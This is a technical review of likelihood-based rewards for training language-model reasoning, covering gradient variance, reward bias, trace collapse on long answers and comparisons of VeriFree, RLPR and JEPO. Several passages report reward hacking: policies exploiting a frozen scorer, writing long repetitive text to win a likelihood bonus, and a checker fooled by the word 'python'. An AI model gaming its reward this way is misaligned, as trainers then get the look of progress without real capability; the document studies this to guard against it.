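Memorized test problems don't fully explain the gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave an OLMo-2 model random rewards on prompts that contained a mathematics instruction followed by random tokens instead of a question. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Prompts of random tokens without the instruction gave sharply different results. The researchers suggest that the instruction brought out useful behaviour the model already had, and that some random updates reinforced it. They report the same pattern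 in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made reasoning worse.

It is unclear how much Qwen2.5-3B would gain from random rewards, because Kwiatkowski's comparison did not include them and these findings come from different models. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) provides the closest evidence, from a test of the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Random rewards did worse in that test than three other rewards that also needed no reference answers, so the content of the reward mattered even for a Qwen model.

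A gain of 35 points for Qwen on MATH is therefore weak evidence that a particular reward carries useful information. Comparing rewards is more reliable, since all the runs started from the same model, but if almost any reward produces much of the gain, differences between them will be hard to see. The Llama results are more convincing, because Llama models mostly gained little from random rewards. Under greedy decoding, Llama scored at least slightly higher on both datasets when trained with any of the likelihood rewards using 32 traces than when trained with checked answers.

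Most of the evidence also comes from small models. The main exception is the 70-billion-parameter Llama that Tang and colleagues trained on MATH, where JEPO did modestly better than a reward based on checking answers. That is encouraging for larger models, but it is a single experiment with the multi-sample bound and doesn't show how the plain log-probability or the probability reward would do at that size.

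## Variance: sources of noise in the gradient

Most of the methods described so far estimate the gradient from 4 to 32 traces per question, so every update is partly random. Some of the randomness comes from which traces the policy samples, and training with checked answers adds more by sampling the answer too. The effect on the update also depends on the scale of the rewards, which determines how much each question counts, and on the length of the trace, because one reward applies to all its tokens. The usual measure of such noise is the variance, the average squared distance of an estimate from its mean.

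### Removing the randomness of the answer

VeriFree never samples an answer to score, and Zhou and colleagues prove that this can't make the gradient noisier. They compare two estimates of the gradient, each from a single trace. The first uses an exact-match check on a sampled answer y, and the second uses the probability reward:

g_check = 1{y = y*} · [ ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, z) ]

g_prob = π(y* | x, z) · [ ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y* | x, z) ]

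For a given trace z, the average of g_check over all the answers the policy might give is exactly g_prob, because every answer except y* contributes zero and y* comes up with probability π(y* | x, z).

The law of total variance splits the variance of a quantity with two random steps into two parts:

Var(g_check) = E_z[ Var_y(g_check | z) ] + Var_z( E_y[ g_check | z ] )

The first part is the variance due to the answer for a fixed trace, averaged over traces. The second is the variance between traces after averaging over the answer, which is the variance of g_prob. Since the first part can't be negative, g_prob has at most the variance of g_check. Replacing a random quantity with its conditional average is called Rao–Blackwellization. Zhou's theorem covers one trace without a baseline, and Tang and colleagues prove the same result for a group of traces with leave-one-out baselines.

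The same split applies to the rewards themselves. Suppose the policy writes one of two traces with equal probability, and the reference answer has a probability of 0.2 after one and 0.6 after the other. Both kinds of reward average 0.4. The exact-match reward is 1 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The probability reward is always 0.2 away from its average, so its variance is 0.04. The difference of 0.20 is the noise from sampling the answer, averaged over the two traces: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 after the first and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 after the second.

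### How much this helps

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the theorem, like the equivalence of the two rewards, requires exact matching and a single correct answer string. If the verifier accepts other wordings, VeriFree's gradient has lower variance but estimates the gradient of a different objective. Adding up the probabilities of all equivalent answers would restore the equality, but Tang and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation and that listing those answers may not be feasible.

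The noise from sampling the trace also remains, and it may be most of the total. By the end of a complete trace, the policy usually puts most of its probability on one answer. If the two traces in the example gave the reference answer probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, the exact-match reward would have a variance of 0.25 and the probability reward 0.24. The probability reward greatly reduces the variance only when the policy's probability is still spread over several answers after its reasoning.

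Zhou and colleagues attribute VeriFree's faster learning to its lower variance, but their comparison runs differed in other ways too. The exact-match runs by Kwiatkowski and colleagues are a cleaner test. When the trained models sampled their answers, the probability and exact-match rewards tied on both datasets for Llama, while the probability reward was about two points behind on both for Qwen. Removing the noise from the answer evidently didn't improve the final policy in these runs, although it could still have made learning faster. The benefit might be larger with fewer traces per question, because averaging over the 32 used here already removes much of the noise.

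*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) analyses another way to reduce the same noise while keeping the checker. The model answers N problems in one response, and the accuracy reward is the share it gets right. If the answers are independent given each problem's chance of success, the variance of this noise is at most 1/(4N), which is 0.25 for one problem and 0.0625 for four. The probability reward removes this noise completely with a single problem, but only under exact matching.

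### What a baseline removes

Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise from sampling traces. To see how much, suppose one parameter controls the choice between the two traces in the example, and raising it favours the better trace, whose reward is 0.6. When the two traces are equally likely, ∇ log π(z | x) is ½ for the better trace and −½ for the worse one. The trace term of the true gradient is therefore ½ × 0.6 × ½ − ½ × 0.2 × ½ = 0.10. The table shows the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the estimate from eight sampled traces.

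| Reward | No baseline | Leave-one-out baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match check | 0.106 | 0.087 |
| Probability | 0.071 | 0.019 |

Both traces have positive rewards, so without a baseline the update makes every sampled trace more likely. If the worse trace happens to be sampled much more often in the group, the parameter moves the wrong way. With a baseline of 0.4, the better trace has an advantage of 0.2 and the worse one −0.2. Making the better trace more likely then moves the parameter in the right direction by the same amount as making the worse one less likely, so the update hardly depends on which trace is sampled. Some noise remains because the leave-one-out baseline estimates the 0.4 from the other seven traces.

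The baseline removes less of the noise when the reward is an exact-match check, because much of that noise comes from sampling the answers. Real policies produce far more than two kinds of trace, so a baseline will rarely remove as much noise as it does here.

Zhou and colleagues tested the leave-one-out baseline by training Qwen3-1.7B without it. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro was lower throughout training and ended more than three points below the full method. By comparison, VeriFree and the model-based verifier tied on that test at the same model size. The ablation compares only one pair of runs, but it suggests that controlling noise from the traces matters more than choosing between these two rewards.

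### One reward for a long trace

The gradient of a trace's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and the trainer multiplies the whole sum by one advantage. Suppose only one step in the trace affects the answer. The other tokens still contribute to every update, with a sign that depends on the trace's score. Their contributions cancel on average but add noise in a finite sample. The variance of this noise grows in proportion to the number of irrelevant tokens, so a trace four times as long has no more signal but about twice the standard deviation from this source.

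Each irrelevant token adds noise in proportion to the average squared advantage. With a baseline of 0.4, this average is 0.24 for the exact-match check in the example and 0.04 for the probability reward. The probability reward therefore also reduces the noise from long traces, provided the policy's answer was uncertain.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues mention this credit-assignment problem as one possible reason long traces take longer to train than short ones, but they didn't test it directly. Dividing each update by the length of the trace doesn't help identify the useful tokens. Tang and colleagues tried two versions of this division in JEPO and found no significant difference in performance.

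### Dividing by the standard deviation

A baseline makes the rewards for one question comparable, but their spread still varies from question to question. GRPO evens out the spread by dividing by the standard deviation. This has a limited effect with right-or-wrong rewards. In a group of eight with at least one right and one wrong answer, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division multiplies the advantages by a factor of between two and three.

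GRPO divides each question's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards. With continuous rewards, that standard deviation can be almost zero, so there is no upper limit on how much the division can magnify the advantages. Take two questions with two traces each. The reference answer has probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 after the two traces for the first question, and 0.000001 and 0.001 after those for the second. With a leave-one-out baseline alone, the advantages are ±0.4 on the first question and about ±0.001 on the second, so the first counts about 400 times as much. After GRPO's division, the advantages are −1 and 1 on both.

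The division can amplify a weak but useful signal on a hard question, but it also amplifies meaningless differences. Suppose all eight traces on an easy question are sound, and their rewards range from 0.97 to 0.98 because of small differences in phrasing. After the division, those differences count as much as the difference between right and wrong answers on another question.

For log-probability rewards, the division mostly reduces the weight of hard questions. The log-probabilities differ by 1.1 on the first question and 6.9 on the second, so without the division the second would count about six times as much. JEPO also divides because of this wide range, then clips the advantages to limit the effect of any remaining outliers. In a group of four, for example, a single outlier can have an advantage of 1.73 after the division, which the clipping reduces to 1.

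RLPR also divides, but VeriFree doesn't, and neither do the log-probability runs by Kwiatkowski and colleagues. The models in those runs learned well on short answers, so the division isn't essential there, at least with 32 traces per question.

In *Native Reasoning Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine the division with a comparison to the no-reasoning score. They subtract that score and clip negative results to zero, as RLPR does, and then normalize each group. They write that this normalization greatly reduces the variance of the gradient. It keeps questions with large rewards from dominating the update, but it can add noise when traces beat the no-reasoning score by only a tiny amount. If only one trace in a group beats that score, it gets the same advantage whether the margin is 0.001 or 0.5.

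Leaving out the division by the standard deviation can also cause trouble, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes for a different kind of reward. A correct answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −p/(1 − p), where p is the confidence the model should have before it answers. At p = 0.99 a wrong answer earns −99, so without the division a few mistakes can dominate an update. The paper proposes multiplying all the rewards for a given p by a power of 1 − p, which limits the penalty without changing how confident the model should be before it answers. Unlike the standard deviation, this factor doesn't depend on which responses the model happened to sample, so it can't magnify chance differences within a group. A likelihood reward has no obvious equivalent of p, since nobody knows in advance how widely the rewards for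 a question will spread.

### Filtering out questions with little variation

Yu and colleagues discard the noisiest groups in RLPR. In training with checked answers, trainers often drop questions that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong. The mean token probability has no natural cut-off between right and wrong, so RLPR instead drops a question if the standard deviation of its rewards is below a threshold.

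Because the rewards lie between 0 and 1, a question on which every trace scores high or every trace scores low must have a small standard deviation. If the rewards average 0.95, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.22. But the filter also drops questions where every trace scores about 0.5, which are neither very easy nor very hard. The rewards for these questions contain little information about which trace is better, so dropping them does little harm.

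The spread of the rewards changes as the policy learns, so a fixed threshold would be too strict at some stages and too lenient at others. RLPR therefore bases the threshold on an exponential moving average of the standard deviations seen in training, which gives recent steps more weight. Yu and colleagues set the scale of the filter to 0.5, which appears to mean that the threshold is half the moving average. If the average were 0.12, the filter would drop questions with a standard deviation below 0.06.

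With a threshold of 0.06, the filter also keeps GRPO's division from multiplying an advantage by more than about 17. However, the filter doesn't save the compute used to generate the discarded traces, because RLPR has to produce and score them before it can calculate the spread of their scores.

Without the filter, RLPR's score fell from 55.4 to 52.5 on TheoremQA and from 56.5 to 55.1 on Minerva Math. The TheoremQA drop is about as large as the one from no longer subtracting the no-reasoning score, and both are small enough that they could be due to chance in single training runs. The ablation also doesn't show why the filter might help. Dropping questions removes noisy updates but also changes which questions the policy trains on, which is why Yu and colleagues describe the filter as a form of curriculum learning.

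### Why more traces can make JEPO noisier

More traces normally make a gradient estimate steadier, because the trainer averages over them. In JEPO's multi-sample bound, the trace term without a baseline is instead a sum:

Σ_i log( (1/n) · Σ_j π(y* | x, z_j) ) · ∇ log π(z_i | x)

All n traces have the same multiplier, the logarithm of the group's average probability. As n grows, this multiplier approaches a constant, the logarithm of the policy's true probability of giving the reference answer. The gradient estimate is then roughly that constant times a sum of n random terms with mean zero, and the standard deviation of this sum grows with the square root of n. The useful signal comes only from small changes in the multiplier between groups and doesn't grow with n.

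JEPO's baseline, the same logarithm computed without the trace in question, removes the large part that all the traces share. For large n, what remains is approximately

A_i ≈ (1/n) · ( π(y* | x, z_i) / (average over the other traces) − 1 )

Each trace's advantage is now its relative lead over the others, divided by n. The sum therefore behaves like an average again, so adding traces reduces the noise without changing the average gradient.

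The next table shows both versions for the example with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, using the same single parameter as before.

| Traces per group | Average gradient | Standard deviation without baseline | Standard deviation with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.275 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.265 | 1.06 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.258 | 1.41 | 0.06 |

With eight traces and no baseline, the noise is more than five times the size of the gradient, so a single update would go in the wrong direction almost as often as in the right one. The baseline reduces the noise to less than a quarter of the gradient's size. This is consistent with JEPO's better results on MATH with more traces, since JEPO includes the baseline.

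## Bias: when a likely answer does not mean good reasoning

The likelihood of a reference answer is biased as a reward in several ways, because an answer can be likely or unlikely for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reasoning before it. Each bias pushes the reward in a consistent direction, so more traces and better baselines can't correct it. They reduce the noise in an update, which only makes the policy learn the bias more reliably.

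### Several correct wordings

Suppose the reference answer is 8/5. After one trace, the policy answers "1.6" with probability 0.5, "8/5" with probability 0.4, and incorrectly with probability 0.1. After another, it answers "8/5" with probability 0.6 and incorrectly with probability 0.4. The first trace leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and the second only 60%, but the probability reward is 0.4 for the first and 0.6 for the second. If these are the only two traces, the update makes the better one less likely.

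Let c be the probability of a correct answer in any wording after a trace, and s the share of c that belongs to the reference wording. The reward is then

R(z) = c(z) · s(z)

which is 0.9 × 0.44 for the first trace and 0.6 × 1 for the second. If s were the same for every trace, the better traces would still get the higher rewards, and the question would merely have less influence on training. With the log-probability reward, even that effect disappears, because log R = log c + log s and the baseline removes a constant log s. An unusual reference wording therefore does little harm by itself. The ranking goes wrong when s differs between traces, for example because some work in decimals and others in fractions. The policy then learns to prefer fractions, which matters little unless decimals suit the problem better.

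Zhou and colleagues tested how much VeriFree loses by using a single wording of each correct answer. They had an 8B model, already trained with a rule-based verifier, answer the competition problems in MATH-12k, and collected the equivalent answers to each question that the symbolic checker Math-Verify accepted. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on the original data and on the data extended with these answers. The added answers improved results slightly on four mathematics tests, and they call the use of one wording a minor limitation.

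The bias against correct paraphrases may be larger outside mathematics. Competition answers have a fairly standard notation, and the extended sets contained only wordings that the checker recognized. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers recognize 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% in general science, where wording varies more. They also cite a study of another method, DARL, as evidence that probability rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases.

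### Giving credit to other wordings

Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, propose a reward that gives partial credit to other wordings without a checker. The policy writes several traces and answers for a question. The reward for an answer a is the average probability of the reference answer over those traces, with more weight on the traces that make a likely:

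ρ(a, y*) = Σ_j π(a | x, z_j) · π(y* | x, z_j) / Σ_j π(a | x, z_j)

Two wordings of the same answer tend to be likely after the same traces, so "1.6" gets credit from the traces that also make "8/5" likely. A wrong answer mostly follows other traces. The table illustrates this using invented probabilities for three traces.

| | "8/5" | "1.6" | "2.5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after a sound trace in fractions | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
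| Probability after a sound trace in decimals | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probability after a faulty trace | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Exact-match reward for this answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Xiao's reward for this answer | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.19 |

If the policy writes the three traces equally often, both rewards average 0.43. Relative to that average, exact matching gives "1.6" and "2.5" the same advantage of −0.43, while Xiao's reward gives "1.6" an advantage of 0.03 and "2.5" an advantage of −0.24.

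Xiao and colleagues prove that their average reward equals that of exact matching for every policy. The full gradients would therefore also be equal, and other wordings of the reference answer would gain nothing. The method helps those wordings only because the trainer treats each reward as a fixed number.

The reward also doesn't distinguish an equivalent answer from a wrong one that the policy often confuses with the right one. In one example from Xiao and colleagues, the problem is to count the positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 that end in 3, and the reference answer is 14. The answer "14" received a reward of 0.752, "13" received 0.313 and "94" received 0.00004. They attribute the reward for 13 to its closeness to 14, but the formula doesn't include numerical distance. The reward was 0.313 because 14 was still fairly likely given the traces that led to 13, as might happen after a counting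 mistake.

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on either 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics or 7,500 problems from MATH. The table gives average accuracy in percent over four mathematics tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

| Training questions | Model | Exact match | Rules | Verifier model | VeriFree | Xiao's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 4B | 46.5 | 47.6 | 47.7 | 44.9 | 48.7 |
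| General | 8B | 49.5 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 48.4 | 52.3 |
| MATH | 4B | 40.5 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 45.5 | 47.6 |
| MATH | 8B | 44.7 | 51.1 | 50.3 | 48.5 | 50.8 |

After training on MATH, exact matching scored more than six points below the rules, which accept equivalent forms. Requiring one wording can therefore hurt performance even in mathematics. VeriFree scored less than three points below the rules, although its reward has the same average as exact matching. Under exact matching, a policy that rarely writes the reference wording gets no reward in most groups, whereas VeriFree can still reward small increases in the probability of that wording.

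On the general questions, however, VeriFree did slightly worse than exact matching, which the theory doesn't explain. The tables don't include the spread between training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Xiao's reward beat VeriFree by 2.1 to 3.9 points in all four settings, which is better evidence that crediting other wordings helps. With 16 traces in the average, training the 4B model on general questions took 67 hours, compared with 59 for VeriFree. With four traces, training took 56 hours and the model still scored 48.0.

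### When the policy scores itself

VeriFree, LaTRO, JEPO, RLPR, GeneralThinker and Xiao's method all compute the reward with the current policy, as did Kwiatkowski and colleagues in their comparison. The model that scores the traces therefore changes with every update. This doesn't affect comparisons within a group, because the same model scores all the traces in it. But rewards from different stages of training aren't comparable, so a rising average reward doesn't prove that the traces have improved.

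In the earlier train example, the probability of the answer "60" was 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 after the four traces. Suppose the policy gradually memorizes "60" as the answer, and the probabilities after the same traces rise to 0.97, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. The average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.87, but the traces are no better. The gap between the highest and lowest rewards also shrinks from 0.8 to 0.17, so the rewards provide less information about which traces to reinforce.

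The answer term can cause this directly, especially when it has full weight even after a trace that contradicts the reference answer. Leaving the term out, as RLPR and GeneralThinker do, removes the direct cause. But the same parameters produce both traces and answers, so answer probabilities can still drift as the traces change. To detect memorization, a trainer could check whether the no-reasoning score is rising as fast as the reward.

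Another solution is to score the answer with a frozen copy of the starting model. Whatever the policy memorizes then has no effect on the reward. If q is the frozen copy's probability, the gradient of the average reward contains only a trace term:

∇ E_z[ q(y* | x, z) ] = E_z[ q(y* | x, z) · ∇ log π(z | x) ]

However, this reward measures how often the old model, rather than the policy, would give the reference answer after the trace, so it is no longer equivalent to exact-match checking of the policy's own answers. The policy may learn to reason in ways the old model can't use, or to write text that raises the old model's probability of the reference answer without improving the policy's own answers. The second model also takes up memory.

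Using a slowly updated copy of the policy as the scorer is a compromise. The copy can adapt to new ways of reasoning, but it also picks up memorized answers after a delay. For example, if the trainer moved the copy's parameters 1% of the way towards the policy's after each step, and the policy stayed fixed, the copy would close about 63% of the gap in 100 steps.

None of the experiments described so far compares these three scorers on reference answers. LaTRO and the GeneralThinker method of Piao and Park both keep a frozen starting model, but neither uses it to score the reference answer.

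The closest available comparison is self-certainty, which rewards a model's confidence in its own response and uses no reference answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the policy learned to exploit a frozen scorer around step 100, while training with the current policy as scorer stayed stable for 150 steps. Self-certainty training collapsed in longer runs by other researchers, so updating the scorer may only delay the problem.

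*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) gives an example of such exploitation. The researchers gave responses that passed a check a bonus for being likely under a reference model. During training, the average log-probability per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but a score for response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Responses grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.71 to 0.18. The policy had learned to write long, repetitive text because such text is easy to predict. It couldn't do quite the same with a fixed reference answer, because it doesn't choose the text that the model scores, but it does choose the trace before that text.

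### Right answers from wrong or unused reasoning

A trace can make the reference answer likely just by stating it. For the train question, a trace might subtract 90 from the 150 km for no good reason and conclude that the answer is 60, and its reward would still be close to 1. A verifier that checks only the final answer would also reward this trace.

The policy doesn't see the reference answer, so it has to calculate, remember or guess it. Under the probability reward, a vague hint brings no more benefit on average than it would under exact matching. If a trace lists 60, 75 and 375 as candidates and so raises the probability of "60" from almost zero to 0.33, the policy will answer "60" a third of the time, and the average reward will be the same under both methods. A hint like this increases the log-probability reward far more. Raising the probability from 0.000001 to 0.33 adds 12.7 to the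 reward, while raising it from 0.33 to 1 adds only 1.1.

Sometimes the policy doesn't use its trace at all. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) studied this by training models on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, which includes algorithmic and logical puzzles. They based the rewards in every run on checked answers and developed two measures of the traces.

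Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on the trace. The program cuts the trace after each of its T tokens and computes the probability p_k that the model gives its answer after the first k tokens. It then compares p_k with p_T, the probability after the whole trace:

CIR = (1/T) · Σ_k JS( p_k, p_T )

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are and is 0 when they are identical. Here each distribution has two outcomes, this answer or any other. Suppose the answer's probability is 0.1 in the first half of the trace and 0.9 in the second. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.37 in the first half and 0 in the second, so CIR is about 0.18. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, CIR is 0, because the answer was as likely before the reasoning as after it.

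Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether the trace makes sense on its own. The program deletes the answer wherever it appears word for word in the trace. GPT-4o-mini then predicts the answer twice, once from the trace alone and once from the trace and the question. The score is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 otherwise.

In the main experiment, with Qwen2.5-3B, CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. To test whether the traces helped, the researchers also trained the model to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was on average about five points less accurate than the one trained to answer directly. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, it was 18 points more accurate. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50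 points.

Applying these findings to likelihood rewards is an inference, but a reasonable one for the probability reward, because it has the same average as exact matching and neither reward depends on whether the steps in the trace are valid. If the policy gives the reference answer the same probability after every trace, all the rewards in the group are equal and the advantages are zero. VeriFree's answer term would still train the policy to give the answer, so accuracy could rise even though the traces had no effect on the answer. With RLPR, which has no answer term, the policy would learn almost nothing from such a question.

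The problem may be less common outside ReasoningGym. In the mathematics runs by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, for example, the traces helped the models trained with the log-probability reward predict the reference answers.

A few demonstrations can make the traces matter more. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues chose eight tasks with scores near zero and fine-tuned the model on traces written by OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. After fine-tuning on 64 traces and the usual reinforcement learning, CIR was about 0.4 and SR about 0.65, compared with about 0.05 and below 0.1 without the traces. Fine-tuning on more traces also generally led to higher final accuracy.

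Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues also tried adding CIR or SR to the reward, which generally raised both measures without demonstrations and kept accuracy about the same. CIR would be easy to add to a likelihood reward, because the program already computes answer probabilities and would only have to repeat this for shortened traces. They didn't test that combination. In their own work, they cut each trace at every tenth of its length to save computation. A policy could still score well on CIR by withholding its answer until the last line, even if the steps before it were wrong.

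### Wrong reference answers

If the dataset contains a wrong answer, both a likelihood reward and a verifier will favour the traces that lead to it. The damage depends on the kind of mistake. If a typo makes the reference for the train question "600", no trace makes that answer likely, so VeriFree's rewards are all close to zero and the question has almost no effect. With a log-probability reward and a full-weight answer term, the policy still learns to say "600". A plausible error such as "75" does more harm under the probability reward, because the trace that divides 150 by 2 gets the highest reward.

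Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers replaced reference answers with wrong answers the model had produced. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. These runs scored the model by checking its answers against the references, and only rechecking the references reversed the loss. Zhou and colleagues took a similar precaution when they filtered VeriFree's training data.

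### Testing the reward against human judgement

Despite these biases, the reward can still be useful if it usually ranks correct responses above wrong ones. Yu and colleagues tested this for RLPR. They took questions from WebInstruct and the mathematics collection DeepScaleR and sampled eight responses to each from a model released by another group. Human annotators marked each response as correct or incorrect, and Yu and colleagues kept 50 questions from each dataset that had responses of both kinds.

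They measured the ranking by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a single question, AUC is the chance that a random correct response scores higher than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. If two correct responses score 0.9 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.5 and 0.1, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75.

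For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the AUC has a simple form:

AUC = ½ + ½ · (r − f)

Here r is the share of correct responses that a verifier accepts, and f is the share of wrong responses it accepts. On general questions, the rule-based verifier had an AUC of 0.61, so r − f was 0.22. If it never accepted a wrong answer, it accepted only 22% of the correct ones. Gupta and Joshi explain that random verifier errors multiply the learning signal by r − f when the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation.

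A trained verifier model scored 0.69 on general questions and 0.92 on mathematics, where the rules scored 0.95. Yu and colleagues report that the mean token probability was at least 20% better than the verifier model on general questions and 2% better on mathematics. Gupta and Joshi put the AUC of the mean token probability on general questions at about 0.90. A model with only half a billion parameters produced better scores than the verifier on both datasets, and averaging the token probabilities worked better than using the likelihood of the whole answer.

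Like the advantage calculation, this test compares responses to the same question, which the correlation from VeriFree's training run does not. Fifty questions are too few for a precise estimate, but the lead on general questions is large. Yu and colleagues also looked for a bias towards longer responses and found an average correlation of only −0.06 between reward and length. But with eight responses per question, the correlation for a single question would have to exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant.

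### Whether the reward survives training

The responses in this test came from a model that hadn't trained on RLPR's reward. A policy that does train on it will gradually write more of whatever scores well, including rare kinds of text that hardly affect the AUC. Suppose one wrong response in 1,000 contains a phrase that gives it an undeservedly high score. These responses lower the AUC by at most about 0.001. But RLPR samples 6,144 responses per training step, so the phrase could appear several times in each step, and every high reward would make it more common.

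Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which the word "python" could make the checker accept a wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when training used a clean checker. They also cite a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. It had withstood deliberate attacks before training, but a policy still learned to exploit its errors. A more accurate verifier doesn't always help much either. xVerify judged answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, but as a reward it improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

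VeriFree's reward has some protection against this bias because the current policy computes it, so a trace can raise the probability reward only by making that policy more likely to give the reference answer. The policy can still memorize or guess answers, but tests on new questions should reveal that. The mean token probability lacks this guarantee because it can rise without the whole answer becoming more likely. Any score from a frozen model also lacks it.

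RLPR's models improved on questions they hadn't trained on, so exploitation of the reward can't have been severe in those runs. But benchmark accuracy doesn't show whether the reward still ranked traces as well at the end of training as it had at the start. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the human-labelled test on responses from the policy as it trains. For verifiers, Gupta and Joshi likewise recommend measuring error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

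## What happens when the reference answer is long

The comparisons so far used short answers, which a program can often check. A reward that needs no verifier would be most useful for proofs, essays and explanations. With such long answers, using the probability or its logarithm as the reward can determine whether the policy learns anything.

### Why the probability reward vanishes

In the study by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the Llama model trained with the log-probability reward gave unseen proofs an average log-probability of −1.11 per token. At that rate, a 300-token proof has a log-probability of −333, so its probability is e⁻³³³, or about 10⁻¹⁴⁵. The 32-bit numbers common in training programs can't represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a probability reward stored that way would be exactly zero for any answer longer than about 90 tokens.

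When the reference answer is long, a better reasoning trace makes no practical difference to the likelihood reward. Suppose that after one trace, half of the answer's 300 tokens have a probability of 0.9 each and the other half 0.12. If a second trace raises the 0.12 to 0.13, the likelihood of the whole answer is still almost zero.

| Reward | First trace | Second trace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
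| Probability | 10⁻¹⁴⁵ | 10⁻¹⁴⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴⁰ |
| Log-probability | −333.8 | −321.8 | 12.0 |
| Mean token probability | 0.510 | 0.515 | 0.005 |

With the probability reward, both traces have an advantage of practically zero. VeriFree weights the answer term by the reward, so that term disappears too, and the policy doesn't even learn to imitate the proofs.

The log-probability still works for long answers because it adds the tokens' log-probabilities instead of multiplying their probabilities. An improvement of 0.04 per token raises it by 12 for a 300-token proof and by 24 for a 600-token proof, so longer proofs count for more in training unless the trainer divides by their length. The mean token probability also works, since it stays between 0 and 1 at any length, but a small improvement in the proof changes it very little.

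### Results on proofs and instructions

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested long reference answers with the same two 3-billion-parameter models as before. They used two datasets. NuminaProof consists of theorems with written proofs, which they selected from the Numina collection. The other is a cleaned version of Alpaca, which contains general instructions with mostly long answers. Each had about 50,000 training and 1,000 test examples. The policy generated four traces per question, each at most 1,024 tokens long, and the main runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

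No program could check these answers, so the researchers measured the probability that the trained models assigned to the reference answers in the test set. The table gives the average log-probability per token, with the average trace length in brackets. The lengths include a few formatting tokens, so SFT has a length of 5 even though it has no trace.

| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
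|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.287 (474) | −1.184 (226) | −1.349 (134) | −1.397 (84) |
| SFT, no trace | −1.113 (5) | −1.017 (5) | −0.938 (5) | −0.891 (5) |
| Log-probability | −1.112 (9) | −1.017 (5) | −0.940 (14) | −0.890 (17) |
| JEPO | −1.110 (34) | −1.022 (14) | −0.944 (15) | −0.898 (17) |
| Mean token probability | −1.116 (9) | −1.022 (10) | −0.951 (9) | −0.899 (15) |
| Probability | −1.286 (470) | −1.186 (225) | −1.577 (59) | −1.298 (17) |

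On proofs, the probability reward barely changed either model. On Alpaca, it made Llama worse and Qwen slightly better. It probably had an effect there because some Alpaca answers are short, and only those have a probability large enough to affect training.

The log-probability reward matched SFT in every column, but only because training with it effectively became SFT. Llama's traces on proofs shrank from 474 tokens to 9, about half of them formatting, so the policy was writing the proof straight after the question. Shrinkage to almost nothing like this is called trace collapse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues present the log-probability as the only kind of reward that works for both short and long answers. It avoids the failure of the probability reward, but these results give no evidence that it can teach a policy to reason before writing a proof.

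Their claim that every other reward fails somewhere also slightly understates how well the mean token probability did, since it came within 0.012 of the log-probability in every column. However, their version of this reward includes an answer term, which RLPR leaves out. Once the trace has collapsed, only the answer term of the update can still improve the proofs, so RLPR itself would probably have done worse.

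### Why the trace collapses

In the untrained models, the reference answer was more likely directly after the question than after a trace. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that the models had little exposure to traces before such text, or that the trace put the question too far from the answer. In either case, a policy can increase its reward fastest by writing a shorter trace.

They also examined how the reward varies with trace length. The untrained Llama model wrote 1,000 traces for each of 100 questions, and they correlated trace length with the log-probability of the reference answer. On proofs, the correlation was only slightly above zero across all the traces together, but clearly negative on average within individual questions.

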